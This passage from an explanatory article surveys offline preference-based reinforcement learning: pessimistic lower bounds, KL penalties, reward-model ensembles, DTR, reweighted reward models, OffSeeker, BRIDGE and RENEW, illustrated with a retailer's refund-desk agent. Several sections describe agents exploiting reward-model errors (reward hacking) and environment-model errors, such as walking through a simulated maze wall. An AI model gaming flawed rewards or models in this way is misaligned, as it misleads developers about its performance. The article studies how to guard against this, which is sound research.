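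Everything in the table is relative to checking because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Without a reference point, the uncertainty about every action would be unlimited. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector $v$ and suggest the most common feature vector in the data. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the actions that agent $\pi$ chooses and $\hat\theta$ holds the fitted weights, its pessimistic value is

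$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the compared pairs differed in each feature, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite. The square root is large if the agent differs from the reference in features that the comparisons rarely varied. The factor $f$ shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons. The resulting agent falls short of the best one by at most about $f$ times the square root computed for the best agent. The records therefore have to cover what the best agent does, but not every bad alternative.

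Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the guarantee to much more general reward functions, including ones that score a run only as a whole. Their algorithm first collects the set $\mathcal R$ of all reward functions that fit the preferences nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \big[J(\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\big],$$

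where $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected reward of agent $\pi$ under $r$, and $\mu$ is the logging agent. The new agent thus has to beat the logging agent by as much as possible under the least favourable plausible reward. Copying the logging agent would give a difference of exactly zero under every reward, so the best achievable minimum is at least zero. If the true reward is in $\mathcal R$, the new agent is therefore at least as good as the logging agent. It also comes close to any other agent that the records cover, given enough comparisons.

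These guarantees apply to an idealised algorithm. Zhan and colleagues note that its search over agents and rewards is computationally hard in general, and they suggest replacing the search with a penalty term in practice. The guarantees also require the true reward to be among the candidates and the judges to follow the assumed preference model.

Coverage is a more serious limitation, because learning from comparisons of whole runs can require data that covers whole runs. In a 20-step task like the combination lock described earlier, a coverage ratio of 2 at every step becomes a ratio of $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the whole run. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of single steps is not always enough, even when the true reward is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie's algorithm OPAC works with coverage of single steps, probably because Ren and Xie assume that one logging agent produced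 the runs, while Zhan and colleagues allow an unfavourable choice of pairs.

Comparisons of two actions in the same state are less demanding. For these, the result from Zhan and colleagues requires records that cover the states the best agent visits and the actions it takes there. The other action in each pair should range over all the alternatives, which a developer can arrange by choosing what to pair with the recorded action. The result assumes that judges compare actions by their value to the best possible agent, and that very small gaps in value are rare.

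### Does caution preserve old habits?

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) criticises pessimistic methods for giving up exploration and generalisation to gain robustness. At the refund desk, an agent that learned from these records would never escalate a case, even if that were the best response to a suspicious request.

Part of the objection fails because a lower bound penalises uncertainty rather than rarity. If 48 of the 50 immediate refunds had succeeded, their lower bound would be about 91%, and the cautious choice would be an action the logging agent took only 5% of the time. A pessimistic method can also combine the best behaviour of several agents in a mixed log, because its guarantees hold relative to any agent that the records cover. An action that no agent took can still have a narrow interval if its features appeared in other actions, although that interval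 is reliable only if the assumed form of the reward is right.

None of this helps with escalation, whose interval runs from 0% to 100%. Avoiding escalation is reasonable while the evidence is missing, but the old records cannot show whether the retailer is losing anything by avoiding it.

### Penalties and ensembles

Large neural networks have no simple formula for a lower bound, so developers use cruder restraints. The most common is a penalty for moving away from a reference agent $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting point of training:

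$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

On average, the penalty equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. For a single choice, the agent that maximises this reward takes each action with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{R(s,a)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference agent checks 95% of the time and refunds at once 5% of the time, and $R$ is 0.80 for checking and 0.86 for refunding at once. With $\beta=0.05$, the new agent refunds at once 15% of the time. With $\beta=0.01$, it does so more than 95% of the time.

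Zhu and colleagues regard such a penalty as a form of pessimism because it keeps the agent where the reward model has data. But the penalty doesn't depend on how much data there is, so the new agent would behave the same whether the 86% came from 50 refunds or 50,000. The criticism about preserving old habits therefore applies more to this penalty than to a lower bound. A weak penalty also gives little protection against errors in the reward model. If the reference agent escalated in 0.1% of cases and the reward model wrongly scored escalation at 0.97, the new agent would escalate about 3% of the time with $\beta=0.05$ and almost always with $\beta=0.01$.

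An ensemble comes closer to a lower bound. A developer trains several reward models and scores each action by the lowest of their scores, or by their average minus a multiple of their spread. This resembles Zhan and colleagues' minimum over all plausible rewards, but with perhaps five candidates. Mistakes that all the models share still get through, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in a 2024 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

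### Staying close to good recorded runs

Value learning can join parts of different runs into a sequence that nobody recorded. This is often useful because a good ending from one run can follow a good beginning from another, but errors in a learned reward can make a worse sequence look better. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. From one starting point, the records contain a good run through state A and a bad run through state B. A run from a different starting point also passes through B but ends well. The reward model gives the last step of that run 3 instead of 2. Value learning then joins the first half of the bad run to this overrated ending and ranks the result above the run through A, which is actually the best.

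Their method, DTR, starts from a network that imitates recorded actions given a target for the total reward still to come. When the target is high, the network reproduces what agents did in high-scoring runs, so it rarely joins different runs together. DTR then adds a learned Q-function:

$$L_\pi=L_{\text{imitation}}-\lambda\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i Q(s_i,\hat a_i)\Big],$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the action that the network proposes. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises steadily during training, so the agent first learns to follow good recorded runs and only later to improve on them.

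Tu and colleagues tested DTR with preferences from crowd workers on nine datasets of simulated walking, hopping and running robots. DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method and 73.3 for implicit Q-learning on a learned reward. On six datasets for a simulated hand, DTR averaged 49.1, compared with 38.1 for implicit Q-learning. Keeping $\lambda$'s coefficient constant lowered DTR's average on the first nine datasets to 79.6.

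More than half of DTR's lead over the best earlier method came from one dataset, recorded from a mediocre agent controlling a hopping robot. DTR was not the best method on any of the three running-robot datasets. Agents can also do well on hopping data when trained with a meaningless reward. The main comparison includes no agent trained on a constant reward, so it is unclear how much handling reward errors helps.

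DTR also uses an ensemble, but for a different purpose. Tu and colleagues found that their reward models gave nearly the same score to every step, and that stretching the average score over a wider range magnified its errors. They therefore put each model's scores on a common scale before averaging them. Without this step, average performance fell from 82.9 to 80.3. Rescaling the true reward made performance worse, so the step helps when learned scores barely differ but not in general.

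### Refitting the reward model to the new agent

A penalty keeps the agent near the reward model's data. The opposite approach is to move the reward model towards the agent. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current agent's behaviour. If $\pi_1$ is the agent that wrote the compared answers $a_w$ and $a_l$, and $\pi_i$ is the current one, the weight of a comparison is

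$$w=\frac{\pi_i(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_i(a_l\mid s)}{\pi_1(a_w\mid s)\,\pi_1(a_l\mid s)}.$$

If the current agent is three times as likely to write one answer and twice as likely to write the other as the agent that originally wrote them, the comparison gets a weight of six. When a reward model cannot be accurate on every answer, these weights prioritize accuracy on the answers the agent now produces. The method alternates between refitting the reward model and training the agent. After each refit, Ackermann and colleagues also measure the KL penalty from the latest agent instead of the original one.

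They trained small language models to summarise posts and to chat, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table shows the share of comparisons each agent won against a reference answer.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 43.7% | 76.1% | 67.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 80.5% | 66.1% |
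| With two refits of the reward model | 73.6% | 89.6% | 69.5% |

The gains are substantial for summaries, but the weights may not be the main cause. In a separate test, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without refitting the reward model, raised the win rate to 67.5%. Weakening the ordinary penalty also helped, though no setting matched the full method. Each of these tests used a single training run.

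Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power of 0.001, because the raw weights vary so widely that a few comparisons would dominate. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The weights still differed, because long answers can have far more extreme ratios, but they differed much less than the theory prescribes.

The problem would be worse for agents' runs. If a new agent is twice as likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, the ratio for that run is about a million. The method also requires the logging agent's probability for every recorded answer, which a developer may not have if the log includes answers from people or a closed model. Finally, weighting cannot add information about actions missing from the comparisons.

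### How far training without new interaction can go

*OffSeeker* is evidence that offline training can produce a capable agent. It was trained from Qwen3-8B, first by imitating 33,000 web research runs by stronger models, then by direct preference optimisation on about 21,000 preference pairs. The table compares its results on six tests of web research and difficult questions with those of WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size whose training included live reinforcement learning.

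| Test | OffSeeker, imitation only | OffSeeker, with preference pairs | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent scores best on three tests. Most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation, and the preference pairs added 1 to 4 points. The effects of live training have varied widely in other systems. It raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on BrowseComp-ZH, while DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1. The agents differ in their data and starting models, so these figures don't show what live training would have added to OffSeeker.

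OffSeeker was also trained on newly collected data rather than old logs. Its imitation runs came from agents searching the live web on newly written tasks, and its preference pairs came from fresh attempts by the imitation-trained model. The paper puts the cost of search calls at about $350 for 50 steps of live training and at zero for its own training. But at its price of $1 per thousand searches, collecting 33,000 runs with about 11 tool calls each could have cost up to $370. The saving comes from being able to reuse the data and from avoiding live training steps, which took 20 to 30 minutes each. A retailer with records from one mediocre agent should not expect similar results.

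### Using old records to ask better questions

Old records can also reduce how much new feedback a developer needs. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) presents BRIDGE, which begins by imitating an expert's runs. It keeps only the agents whose distribution of runs is close enough to the imitator's, measured by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. BRIDGE then runs pairs of the remaining agents and collects feedback on which run is better, choosing the pairs whose comparison is most uncertain.

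The permitted distance shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of expert runs $n$. Over $T$ rounds of questions, the total loss from using inferior agents is at most about

$$\sqrt{T\log(1+T/n)}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{n\,\gamma_{\min}}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of any state and action that the expert ever visits. For a fixed $T$, the loss approaches zero as expert runs accumulate. In two small discrete tasks and two simulated robot tasks, BRIDGE lost less than either imitation alone or preference learning without the records.

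The theory assumes that the recorded expert is the best possible agent. Macuglia and colleagues tested violations of this assumption in a grid world by replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones. The table shows the share of candidate agents that remained after filtering.

| Recorded runs | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 58.5% | 80.4% | 95.3% |
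| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

More runs narrow the search greatly when the records are clean, but when 20% of actions are random, 1,000 runs rule out almost nothing. Consistent mistakes could be worse than random ones, because they might lead BRIDGE to exclude the best agent, and no later question could then bring it back. When records are imperfect, it would be safer to use them to decide which questions to ask first, without excluding anything permanently.

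### Repairing a model of the environment

Some offline methods, including Zeng and colleagues', train an agent inside a learned model of its environment. The agent may then exploit errors in that model as well as in the reward. In one of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' examples, a simulated maze lets the agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. A judge might choose the shortcut if asked which run is better, but would reject it if asked which is more realistic.

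RENEW uses answers to the question about realism. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with the log-probability that the environment model $\hat P$ gives to a stretch of a run:

$$\ell(\tau)=\sum_t\log\hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\ell(\tau_1)-\ell(\tau_2)\big).$$

RENEW generates most of its questions from states where several copies of the environment model make different predictions. Each answer makes realistic transitions more likely and unrealistic ones less likely.

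In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 answers to RENEW's questions raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions started from random states. In twenty-by-twenty mazes, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%, compared with 93.2% for random starting states. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW's questions improved the model, while 100,000 answers to random questions made it worse.

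However, preferences are an inefficient substitute for real observations. A model trained from scratch on preferences needed about a million answers to match or beat one trained on 1,000 observed transitions. All the answers came from a program that knew the true environment, and the experiments measured prediction errors, not whether agents trained in the repaired model did better. If a retailer can safely send 1,000 calls to a test copy of its refund system, it should do that first. Judgments of realism are more useful where such tests are dangerous or impossible.

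### What to collect first

New data are most useful for actions that an optimised agent favours but the records lack. To find them, a developer can train a lightly constrained agent against the reward model, without deploying it, and list the actions it chooses far more often than the logging agent did. Errors in the reward model would do the most harm on these actions, but some of them could also be better than what the logging agent usually did.

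Lack of data alone is a poor guide to which comparisons to request. Zhu and colleagues point out that a purely exploratory learner would compare the actions whose difference in features the records cover worst, but many of these actions may be unpromising, like those OPRIDE avoids. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes considering only agents that could still be nearly optimal, given the records, and requesting a preference between the two whose comparison is most uncertain.

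The refund desk's intervals allow a simple version of this test. An option is worth investigating if its upper bound exceeds the best lower bound, which is 77.5% for checking. Immediate refunds qualify, with an upper bound of 95.6%, and so does escalation, with 100%. The retailer could therefore gain at most about 18 percentage points by switching from checking to immediate refunds, and at most 22.5 by switching to escalation. If escalation really succeeds 60% of the time, about 50 trials would typically bring its upper bound down to 74% and rule it out.

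To evaluate immediate refunds, the retailer should randomize the first action in easy cases, which removes the confounding. If the true success rates are 95% for checking and 86% for refunding at once, about 160 cases of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The kind of data to collect depends on what is missing:

| What the records lack | What to collect |
|---|---|
| A clear label for a close pair | Another judgment of the same pair, with no new runs |
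| An action that the new agent favours | Trials in a test system, or in live cases where a person approves each action |
| The new agent's own mistakes | Its highest-scoring runs, with human labels |
| A new rule, such as a 14-day refund period | New labels for old runs near the changed limit |

Trials should begin with actions that someone can undo, such as escalating a case, which only wastes some staff time if it is a mistake. A wrong payment may be impossible to recover. After each round, the developer has to retrain the reward model and repeat the search, because correcting the score of one overrated action can leave another overrated action with the highest score. The developer can stop collecting data when no remaining option could improve results enough to justify testing it.
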